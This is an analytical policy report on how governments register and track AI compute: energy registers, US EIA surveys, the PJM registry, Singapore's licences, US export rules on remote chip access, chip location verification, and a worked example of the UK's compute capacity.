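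The panel offered partial replies. Cardani said that operators might think they were doing well but the rest of the world could not see it, and that governments need data to refine their policies. Lawrence's evidence suggests that companies collect more data when they are required to report it. These are good reasons to ask for data, but they don't solve a landlord's problem of counting the servers in a hall that its tenant controls.

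It would be better to divide the reporting duty between the colocation company and its tenants. The company can report each tenant's name and contracted power, which it already knows, and tenants can report the equipment they have installed. Non-disclosure agreements are a weaker obstacle than the company's lack of knowledge about that equipment, because a legal duty to disclose normally overrides a private contract. Legislators may still need to make this explicit and protect trade secrets in return.

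In answer to Moloney's question about purpose, a regulator has to know something about the computing to judge how much useful work a data centre gets from its electricity. A good PUE shows only that little power goes to cooling and other overheads, so a hall of idle servers can have an excellent score. Using an energy law to find out who could train a frontier model is harder to justify. A legislature that wants chip counts for that reason would do better to pass a law with that stated purpose, which is the approach behind rules that track chips and customers.

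### Federal surveys in the United States

Totals for the electricity used by American data centres are still estimates. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives the usual figure, which comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It is 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity, which is an average draw of about 20 GW. The figure includes every kind of data centre except cryptocurrency mines.

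The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, first tried a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency mines, which it began in 2024 under emergency authority. According to a Reuters article on CNA, the survey stopped after two mining companies sued, claiming that it was rushed and invasive. A government that rushed to map AI compute could face the same complaint.

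EIA has since proceeded more slowly. In March 2026 it began three voluntary pilots, announced in *EIA launches pilot survey on energy use at data centers* (EIA, 2026). It used web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state, and interviews in northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one data centre in the region. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, server metrics and cooling. A company with twenty sites could report on just one, so EIA could use the answers to test its questions but not to calculate a regional total.

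EIA told senators in a letter that it expected to finish the pilots by 30 September and then planned to develop a mandatory survey, with public notice and comment under the Paperwork Reduction Act. It probably has the power to do so. A letter published by Senator Warren's office cites the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which lets EIA require "energy consumption and related data" from facilities that are major energy consumers. A court might have to settle whether the number of accelerators in a building counts as related data.

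The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes the notice for Form EIA-872, an annual survey of data centres with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. EIA would run it in 2027 and collect figures for 2026. The survey would cover energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics", but the notice does not list the questions. It also leaves open whether filing would be mandatory, despite the plan in EIA's letter. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the form still needs federal approval.

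According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the legal-news service JD Supra, the planned US survey of data centre electricity use defines a facility as a separate building or clearly defined area for IT equipment, together with its supporting infrastructure. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling also has to report. An AI hall inside a larger building could therefore count as a facility if it had clear boundaries.

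EIA expects about 1,400 respondents to file once a year. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, so if each response covers one facility, the survey would reach roughly a quarter of them, presumably including nearly all the large ones. EIA estimates the total burden at 12,200 hours and $1.16 million, or about 8.7 hours and $830 per response. Asking for the number and type of accelerators would add little to that for operators that own them, but colocation companies would have the same difficulty as in Europe.

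Confidentiality is the bigger obstacle to using the survey for AI oversight. EIA would collect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 and publish only aggregates. The act limits information collected under its confidentiality pledge to statistical purposes, so EIA could not pass a company's form to an agency that wanted to regulate the company's AI work. The pledge encourages honest answers, but it also means regulators could not get a list of sites to visit from the survey, even if it asked detailed questions about chips.

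The survey's results would be late as well as anonymous. Figures for 2026 published at the end of 2027 would be a year old, and at the recent rate of growth, the world's stock of AI compute would have grown by a factor of 2.6 during that year.

The Taiwanese summary says that Congress also passed a bipartisan bill on affordability and jobs on 1 December, which requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its regular survey of electricity companies. If this second-hand account is right, EIA would get some of its data from companies that have no tenants' secrets to protect but know nothing about the machines at the sites.

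The proposed Data Center Oversight Act is stricter. Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*, reports that Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced it in late October. EIA would have to collect and publish information on existing and proposed data centres, including their ownership, energy and water use, and any costs that might pass to other customers. Operators would also have to reveal whether a site's owners had signed non-disclosure agreements with public officials. Companies that failed to report or gave misleading answers could face fines of up to $1 million a day, a far heavier penalty than Finland's. The Act would make owners public, but a regulator would still have to estimate compute, because the required information reflects local worries about utility bills and neighbourhoods.

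### PJM's registry of large users

A grid operator can list data centres without asking them anything. PJM Interconnection manages the grid in 13 states of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, including Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. In July 2026 it proposed a registry of new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reports that PJM expects data centres and other large users to add 70 GW of demand by 2038. PJM's members had voted for a voluntary registry, but its board decided this would not do enough to cover the supply shortage.

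The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the registry on 9 October. Under the approved scheme, PJM records each facility's location, its supply of generating capacity and its ramp schedule (the dates by which its demand will grow), according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*. FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* adds that the utilities must report their customers, and that the registry opened on 12 October. The registry is the newest of these instruments to take effect, less than three months after PJM announced it.

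PJM had wanted to act on the registry. From June 2027, it could have reduced supply, with compensation, to large users without their own generation before it took the last steps ahead of an emergency. FERC rejected that part, finding that the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might discriminate against large users (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM therefore has the registry, but the states decide whose supply to cut first. Anyone who hoped to enforce AI rules through the electricity supply would face the same division of powers.

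The registry's purpose limits its use as a source on AI. For that purpose, a factory and a data centre with the same peak demand are equally relevant. The utility knows who signed for the connection, but that may be a colocation company or a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. The registry covers only PJM's territory, so it leaves out Colossus 2 in Memphis and Stargate in Abilene. A list of grid customers can also miss or understate a site that generates its own power, as Colossus 2 does with its gas turbines. The Finnish rule avoids this last problem because operators must notify NESA before construction even if they haven't signed a grid agreement.

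### Singapore's licences

Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill, which the government introduced on 8 September 2026, would go further than a register by requiring large operators to hold a licence by mid-2027. The Straits Times' *Data centre operators seek adequate time to meet green targets* describes two licences. A data centre licence, required from 3 MW of power for computing equipment, would impose energy-efficiency rules. A foundational digital infrastructure licence, required from 10 MW, would impose duties on security, business continuity and incident reporting.

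Cloud companies also need the second licence if their revenue in Singapore averages more than S$100 million a year over three years. This makes the bill unusual, because the other instruments start from a building or a grid connection rather than the company that holds the customers' records. The government has not yet set the detailed duties, but it intends to base them on its 2025 guidelines, which advise cloud companies to keep audit logs for investigating security incidents. These logs could later help establish who had used a cluster, though the bill's aim is to keep banking, transport and shopping services running.

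A revenue threshold suits that aim better than it suits AI oversight, because a company that rents an entire cluster to one foreign developer might earn little from users in Singapore. If the company ran the cluster in a data centre of 10 MW or more, the data centre would need a licence anyway, but the authorities would be dealing with the data centre's operator.

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) would receive the incident reports. A licensee that failed in its duties on cybersecurity, continuity or incident reporting could be fined up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. Roughly two-thirds of Singapore's 70 or so data centres would need both licences. That gives about 47 sites with at least 10 MW, few enough for officials to ask every operator what the machines are for.

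### What megawatts and operators reveal about AI

Most of the thresholds are low enough to cover sites that could carry out large training runs. At 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, 1 MW of IT power could run about 780 H100s, which would need around a year to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. Finishing in 90 days would take about 4 MW, well above the Finnish, European and proposed federal thresholds. PJM's threshold is the exception, because a site large enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP could stay off the registry. Such a run needs about 46 MW of site power on H100s and roughly 29 MW on the newer B200s.

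If operators report honestly, a registered figure for IT power is better than an outsider's estimate from images of cooling equipment. Estimating the number of chips from that figure still requires knowing what hardware the data centre contains.

Combining fields could help identify which data centres hold AI compute. The Finnish draft included IT power and the floor area of server rooms, and dividing power by area gives the power density. Racks of modern accelerators draw far more power than racks of storage or web servers, so a very dense hall is a likely place to find AI compute. Weather services and research laboratories also run dense machines, so power density would only help to choose which operators to question first.

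For a 30 MW colocation hall in Finland, the register would give the address, the operator, the company in control and the countries of remote administration. NESA could calculate that the hall has room for at most about 23,500 H100s, but it could not tell whether the hall contains a single cluster used by one developer, accelerators shared by forty tenants, or no accelerators at all. To find out, someone with the legal power to ask would have to question the operator and then, probably, the tenants.

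The table compares the instruments. Each H100 count is the maximum that a site at the threshold could run if it contained nothing else.

| Instrument and status | Threshold | Main fields | Holder and confidentiality | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, HE 282/2026: before Parliament on 20 November 2026 | 0.5 MW of IT power (390 H100s) | Control, operator, intended use, power, water, countries of remote administration | NESA; publishes aggregates, shares site data with designated bodies | Order to comply, with a conditional fine |
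| EU Energy Efficiency Directive: in force | 500 kW of IT power (390 H100s) | Energy, PUE, waste heat, renewables, server and storage capacity | European Commission; aggregates, plus some data that operators publish | National authorities; in Finland, rights to information and inspection |
| United States, Form EIA-872: open for comment to 26 January 2027 | 1 MW of IT power (780 H100s) | Energy use, physical and operational characteristics | EIA; aggregates only, for statistical use | Notice leaves open whether filing is mandatory |
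| United States, Data Center Oversight Act: introduced October 2026 | Large data centres | Ownership, energy, water, costs to other customers | EIA; publishes the information | Fines of up to $1 million a day |
| PJM registry: in operation since 12 October 2026 | 50 MW of demand (36,000 H100s) | Location, capacity supply, ramp schedule | PJM, for grid planning | Duty on utilities; no priority power to cut off large users |
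| Singapore, Digital Infrastructure Bill: introduced 8 September 2026 | 3 MW and 10 MW of IT power (2,350 and 7,800 H100s), or cloud revenue | Licence details, energy efficiency, security incidents | IMDA receives incident reports and shares relevant ones with the cybersecurity agency | Up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of local turnover |

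## Rules that track chips and customers

Energy registers and surveys cover buildings and their power supply, while other rules track accelerators or the customers who rent them. The United States has written most of these other rules, and it can apply some of them outside its territory because American companies design most AI chips. Its first attempt would have recorded the largest American-held clusters. Its newest rule applies to chips abroad and requires sellers to find out who is renting them.

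### Executive Order 14110 and the proposed reporting rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, came close to creating an official map of large AI clusters. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023). Developers of the most capable models also had to report their training activities, who held the model weights, and the results of safety tests. If OpenAI trained such a model on Microsoft's machines, Microsoft would report the cluster and OpenAI would report the training run, so officials could match the owner with the user.

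The order set provisional thresholds, which the Secretary could change. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, were connected by a network of over 100 gigabits a second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations a second for training AI. A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences.

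The cluster threshold was ambiguous because the order did not specify the numerical precision at which companies should measure their machines, as Data Center Dynamics noted at the time. It takes about 101,000 H100s to perform 10^20 16-bit operations a second. An H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations, so 50,500 are enough on that basis. Manufacturers also advertise speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the rated speed again. It was therefore unclear whether a company with 60,000 H100s had to report.

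At either precision, the order's threshold for reporting a cluster was well above the computing power needed to train a model at its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. At 40 per cent utilisation, 101,000 H100s would complete that many operations in 29 days, and 50,500 would take 58. But about 32,500 could do it in 90 days, so a company could have trained a reportable model on a cluster that nobody had to report. Developers' duty to report such models would have covered that gap, provided they complied.

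The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, was responsible for collecting the reports. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. In January 2024 it sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developers. On 11 September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024).

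The proposal raised the required network speed to more than 300 gigabits a second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. A developer that joined two campuses with a fast enough link would therefore have had to count them as one cluster. BIS also excluded sparsity from the calculation and specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. It still didn't specify the numerical precision, so the threshold could be equivalent to either 50,500 or 101,000 H100s.

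American companies, citizens and residents would have had to tell BIS each quarter about any such cluster or training run, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop filing. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the work would take 5,000 hours a year in total. That is about 330 hours each if there were 15 companies, far more than EIA's proposed energy survey would take.

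The duty extended to foreign branches of American companies, so it would have reached some clusters abroad, but not one that a Singaporean company owned in Malaysia. The map would have been for the government's own use, because BIS would have kept the answers confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the president decides that withholding the information is contrary to national defence. The topics that BIS's questions had to cover were all about models: training, weights, test results and other safety information. The order also required officials to collect the location and capacity of clusters, so they would have had to add questions about these.

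The order also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to verify their customers' identities and record their names, payment details and the internet addresses they logged in from. These records would have covered users missing from a register of owners.

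President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to the AI legislation database AGORA (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), and no final version appears to have followed. A government that revived the rule would probably want a higher threshold. The 96 sites that Epoch AI was tracking in November 2026 averaged about 165,000 H100e, over the old limit at either precision.

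### The US rule on remote access

The next US rule grew out of export controls on China. Since late 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell the most advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the buyer is in a third country. But according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could apparently still rent time on the same chips in data centres elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule, which binds companies before the agency has finished taking comments. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

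The main provision applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". The same applies to re-exporting the hardware or transferring it within a foreign country. A company counts as a restricted-country company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a licence is also necessary if a customer from elsewhere uses the compute to train or supply models for a restricted-country company.

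Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the calculation is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre crosses the threshold with its 758th H100, which means it needs 95 eight-chip servers. An H100 has the same TPP at 8 and 16 bits because it performs half as many operations per second at 16 bits, so using TPP avoids the ambiguity in the 2023 order.

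It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit: 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s, as National Law Review calculates. On these figures a B300 counts as 3.4 H100s, probably because BIS uses the bit length that gives a chip its highest score and the B300 is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic. That speed helps more with running models than with training them, so two data centres with equal TPP may differ in how much training they can do.

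BIS set a low threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework that it never enforced and has now formally rescinded. The rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. With 758 H100s, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take more than a year, but a run the size of DeepSeek's R1 would take only about five months. The limit would therefore have kept companies from restricted countries well below frontier scale without stopping them from training useful models.

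An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between sites. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026), even if the link is only digital. The 2023 order applied to machines in one building, and the 2024 proposal applied to machines connected by a fast network. The new test is broader because two sites could share workloads over a link far too slow for a single training run.

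It is less clear whether several customers count together. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at the same site. WilmerHale's account suggests adding up everything that restricted-country companies receive there, which would put the site over the limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the total for each customer group, which would leave all ten below it. It is harder to detect a single Chinese company that rents 500 H100s from each of three unrelated operators. If the sites are not linked, each stays below the limit, and no operator can see what the customer has rented from the others.

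### Checks on customers and reports to BIS

The rule depends on know-your-customer checks at two levels. The data centre must find out who directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. The company selling it chips must get evidence of those checks and be able to show it to BIS. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

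This presumption gives operators a strong commercial reason to answer. An operator that can't satisfy its chip supplier may get no more chips, whereas one that ignores its duty under the Finnish register bill faces an order and perhaps a fine. The weakness is that most of the information stays in company files. BIS can demand it, but the rule does not create a central list of tenants that officials could search.

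The duties continue after the sale. If a data centre later starts renting enough compute to restricted-country companies, BIS treats the change as a transfer that requires a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were already doing this when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't may face restrictions on future exports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

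The rule exempts compute that only runs commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts. To use this exception, the supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP it receives and what checks took place. Katten warns that the exception seems to be contradicted by the rule's preamble, under which operators serving such customers also need a licence after 90 days. The exception is also hard to police, because accelerators used for recommender systems can later be switched to training language models.

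A second provision now requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for, because BIS considers these countries a high risk for diversion. According to Holland & Knight, chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except in transactions between preapproved companies.

For the first five countries, recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. A second article on the rule in the National Law Review (2026) lists the report's required contents: the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The report is due by the first business day of the following month. If a supplier ships 5,000 B300s to Microsoft in Malaysia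 in January 2027, BIS should have the details by 1 February.

This rule comes closer to an official chip inventory than anything else now in force. BIS could add up these reports and the licences it grants to keep a running total of new American-designed accelerators in each of the five countries, by owner and model, without relying on satellite photographs or assumptions about cooling. The total would leave out chips already there before November 2026, and a report made at delivery goes out of date if the chips move. The US government would hold the data, so the Malaysian government would have to request a copy.

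For the hypothetical cluster in Malaysia with a Singaporean operator and a Chinese-owned tenant, the rule gives the US government a claim it might otherwise lack. The rule covers the rental because the tenant's parent company is Chinese, so the operator needs a licence if the tenant uses more than 757 H100s. If Microsoft were the operator, new deliveries would be exempt from the Malaysian licence requirement, but the limit on the tenant's access would still apply.

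The rule would not apply if the same tenant rented the same chips in Texas. Export controls apply when goods leave the country, and National Law Review points out that hardware in an American data centre has not been exported. The customer checks therefore do not cover the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute.

### The dispute over legal authority

Export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technology, and a company that rents out computing time hands over none of these. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to access through the cloud. That support could be read as a sign that BIS doesn't already have this authority. The House of Representatives passed the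 bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law.

BIS replies that it is regulating the chips. Its regulations define a transfer within a foreign country as a change in an item's end use or end user, so a transfer can happen without anyone moving the item. On this view, when a Malaysian data centre starts renting its accelerators to a Chinese company, their use changes and the operator needs permission. In the rule, BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". Someone can also ask Congress for a clearer law while believing that the old one is sufficient.

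This reasoning is most convincing for new sales, because BIS has long set conditions on where exported chips go and how buyers use them. It is less convincing for an operator that lawfully bought its chips years ago and has kept serving the same customers. WilmerHale observes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such an operator would violate by continuing without a licence after the 90 days.

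BIS's position on past rentals is the hardest to defend. It now says that the 2023 controls already required a licence if a company from a restricted country was a data centre's main remote user, with more than half of its computing power, and it encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Its earlier *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, dated the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries to 17 November 2023. But Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that in May 2025 BIS described training models for Chinese companies on rented chips as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, so operators could reasonably have concluded that other rentals were legal.

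BIS's announcement described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed. If a court struck down the control on rentals but left the rules on sales in place, sellers would still have to ask about a data centre's customers before each shipment, but operators would have much less reason to investigate customers who arrived after the last one.

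### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia has started collecting its own information on chips. In July 2025, its trade ministry began requiring permits for US-made high-performance AI chips entering or leaving the country, according to Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. A month earlier, the ministry said it was examining press reports that a Chinese company had used servers in Malaysia to train language models. Permits can show how many chips cross the border, but not which building they end up in or who uses them.

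In November 2026 the trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. This would link the chips to particular sites and let officials compare the two figures. If a data centre declared 5,000 H100s and a demand of 30 MW, the chips would account for about 7 MW under Epoch AI's doubling rule, and officials could ask what uses the other 23 MW. It might be ordinary web servers or undeclared accelerators.

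The plan covers only chips under export control, so some accelerators could legally go undeclared. A site full of older or weaker accelerators might have to declare only its electricity. The plan is therefore better suited to reassuring the US government about chip diversion than to measuring Malaysia's total AI compute.

The ministry also has no data on the data centres' Chinese customers, and import and electricity figures would not provide any. Operators will have to collect much of this information anyway if they want to keep buying American chips. Malaysia could require them to file the same ownership checks with the ministry, which would take little extra work. The ministry would then know who the tenants were without relying on another government's records.

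### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A permit or sales report shows where a chip was supposed to go, while location verification tests where it is now. Each chip stores a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The signature shows which chip answered. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

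In optical fibre, signals travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 800 km of fibre, and the chip is no more than 400 km away. A cautious inspector would use the speed of light itself, since part of the route could be a radio link, and get 600 km:

maximum distance = speed of signal × round-trip time ÷ 2

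China's southern coast is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds therefore can't be in China. It could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, which all have territory close enough. More servers in different places would narrow the area, but it would still be hard to tell which side of a border a chip is on when large data centres are close to that border, as they are between Singapore and Malaysia.

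In this test, an owner can delay a chip's reply to make it seem farther away than it is, but can't make it seem closer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one is weak evidence that it is far away, since network congestion can also delay an honest reply. If a chip doesn't reply at all, a smuggler may have it, or its owner may have switched it off for repairs. The evidence also depends on the key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracted the key could leave a small device in Singapore to reply while the chip ran in Shenzhen.

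Even a perfect location check, which is meant to catch diverted chips, would not identify the user. If a Chinese company rents accelerators in Malaysia over the internet, the chips are where the seller said they would be, so they pass every location test. The remote-access rule deals with such rentals.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before both houses of Congress, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. The American chip makers' trade association, SIA (2026), opposed it in March, arguing that Congress should not impose "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". This objection is stronger against adding new circuits to a chip than against timing a chip's replies to check its location, which can use keys that recent Nvidia chips already hold for other security purposes. Congress often passes export-control measures as part of the annual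 defence bill, which usually gets its final votes in December, so the Act could become law without a separate vote.

### The thresholds compared

At 16-bit precision, the cluster threshold in the 2023 US order is equivalent to about 130 times as many H100s as the limit in the 2026 US rule. The 2023 threshold would have identified the few companies able to train a frontier model quickly. The 2026 limit is low because the rule is meant to deny compute to particular foreign companies, and most of the data centres it affects will be far too small for frontier training.

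For H100s, the 12 million TPP limit is almost the same as the 1 MW threshold in the proposed US energy survey. The two will diverge as chips improve, because newer hardware provides more computing power per megawatt. A TPP threshold will still represent about the same computing power, but less equipment will be needed to reach it. Five racks of GB200s are already enough, and an installation that small would be almost impossible to identify in a satellite image.

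The table assumes 16-bit training on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. On the 8-bit reading, the first row would show 50,500 H100s and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Threshold | H100s | FLOP possible in 90 days | Parties it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 operations a second (2023 order, revoked; 2024 proposal) | 101,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | American holders of the largest clusters, mostly hyperscalers; developers who rent would appear through the separate duty to report training runs |
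| 12 million aggregate TPP (US rule in force since 19 November 2026) | 758 | 2.3 × 10^24 | Restricted-country customers of data centres outside the United States, and the operators serving them; known to suppliers, and to BIS through licence applications or on request |
| 1 MW of IT power (proposed Form EIA-872) | 780 | 2.4 × 10^24 | Operators of US data centres of every kind, known only to EIA; no tenants |

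## The United Kingdom as a worked example

The United Kingdom is a good test of how complete a national compute map can be. Its government has published a plan for AI compute with an evidence annex, and Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, has its headquarters in London. But public evidence is far better for the state's machines than for private ones, which provide most of the country's compute.

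### The public machines

The state provides AI compute mainly through the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which so far consists of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), a plan from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), puts the AIRR's capacity at 21 "AI exaFLOPS" (one exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second). The government promises over £1 billion to raise this to 420 by 2030. An independent map, *UK public-sector AI compute*, lists 21 for Isambard-AI alone and one more for Dawn.

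| System | Host | Funder | AI capacity | Access | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol | Government, through the AIRR | About 21 exaFLOPS | AIRR tracks | Installed |
| Dawn | University of Cambridge | Government, through the AIRR | About 1 exaFLOPS | AIRR tracks | Installed |
| AIRR expansion | New supercomputers and rented cloud capacity | Government (over £1 billion), possibly with private partners | 420 exaFLOPS in total by 2030 | AIRR tracks | Announced |
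| New national supercomputer | University of Edinburgh | Government (up to £750 million) | No AI figure; a top-five machine by 2025 standards | Scientists, with industrial access | Announced, due in 2027 |

Universities, public bodies and companies can apply to run short projects on the AIRR through its general-use track, while longer allocations go to scientific priorities such as fusion and medical research. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and its Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, have reserved capacity that they allocate themselves. Because users have to apply, the government can know who is using its machines and for what, but it has no comparable source of information about private clusters.

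Even the public list has gaps. The independent map covers 22 facilities, but only Isambard-AI and Dawn have a published figure for AI capacity. Many of the others rely mainly on general-purpose processors, so an AI figure would mean little. DSIT also warned in July 2025 that most public research systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months, so a list from that year is already going out of date.

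### Public capacity and one American site

Comparing the AIRR with other clusters requires converting its exaFLOPS into H100e, but the Roadmap does not give the precision behind its figure. The independent map rates each H100 at 3,958 trillion operations a second, which is its 8-bit speed with sparsity, the shortcut that doubles a chip's advertised speed. On this basis, 22 exaFLOPS equals about 5,600 H100e. Using the H100's 8-bit rating without sparsity, it would equal about 11,100.

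Electricity use suggests that the lower figure is right. In the Roadmap's evidence annex, DSIT (2025) calculates that Isambard-AI and Dawn together provide less than 0.01 GW (10 MW) of compute. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 5,600 H100s would need about 8 MW and 11,100 would need nearly 16 MW.

The table compares the AIRR with SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, using Epoch AI's estimate for June 2026 and the same conversion throughout.

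| Capacity | Status | AI exaFLOPS | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR in April 2026 | Installed | 22 | 5,600 |
| AIRR target for 2030 | Announced | 420 | 106,000 |
| Colossus 2 in June 2026 | Installed, by outside estimate | 4,400 | 1,112,000 |

Colossus 2 therefore has about 200 times the AIRR's present capacity and ten times its 2030 target. If DSIT's target figure excludes sparsity, Colossus 2 would still have five times the target capacity.

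However, the public machines are large enough to matter for oversight. At 40 per cent utilisation, Isambard-AI could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-4's, in about eight weeks. The full 2030 capacity could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in four weeks if it were a single cluster, but the government plans to spread it over several machines and cloud services.

### Private and planned sites

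The annex reports that about 330 British data centres had 1.8 GW of IT power in 2024. These figures come from the consultancy McKinsey, which used a commercial dataset of data centres, investment figures and interviews with experts. The government had no register to take them from. In the middle scenario, 0.5 GW of the capacity was for AI in 2025. That could power about 390,000 H100s, or 70 times the AIRR, if they used all of it.

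Hyperscalers dominate the British market, mostly by leasing space from wholesale colocation companies. This arrangement accounts for 58 per cent of the country's data centres, according to DSIT. A list of building owners would therefore include many landlords whose tenants own the machines.

The evidence on particular sites is patchy. The table lists the main named sites and the wider pipeline.

| Site or group | Owner, operator and tenant | Size | Status |
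|---|---|---|---|
| Waltham Cross, Hertfordshire | Google; its division of the chips between internal users and cloud customers is unpublished | AI compute unpublished | Installed |
| Loughton, Essex | Developer Nscale; Microsoft has withdrawn | £2 billion project | Announced, with doubtful power supply |
| AI Growth Zones | Different developers at each site; many tenants not yet known | Goal of at least 500 MW at each main site by 2030, and over 1 GW at one | Announced, with sites at different stages |
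| 71 projects with financial commitment | Many companies | About 20 GW of electricity demand | Mostly announced |

AI Growth Zones are areas where the government helps developers get land, power and planning permission for very large data centres. By early 2026 it had named five: Culham in Oxfordshire, North East England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire. The Roadmap calls for at least 6 GW of AI-capable data centre capacity by 2030, about three times the country's existing total for all data centres.

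Announced capacity is a poor guide to what developers will build. Gabbatiss (2026), in *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*, cites the energy regulator Ofgem's count of about 140 proposed data centres, which would need 50 GW, more than Britain's average electricity demand of 37 GW in 2025. Ofgem expects a significant number of the projects to fail. The 71 with financial commitment would need about 20 GW. The 20 GW refers to electricity demand, so it can't simply be added to the 1.8 GW of IT power in existing data centres.

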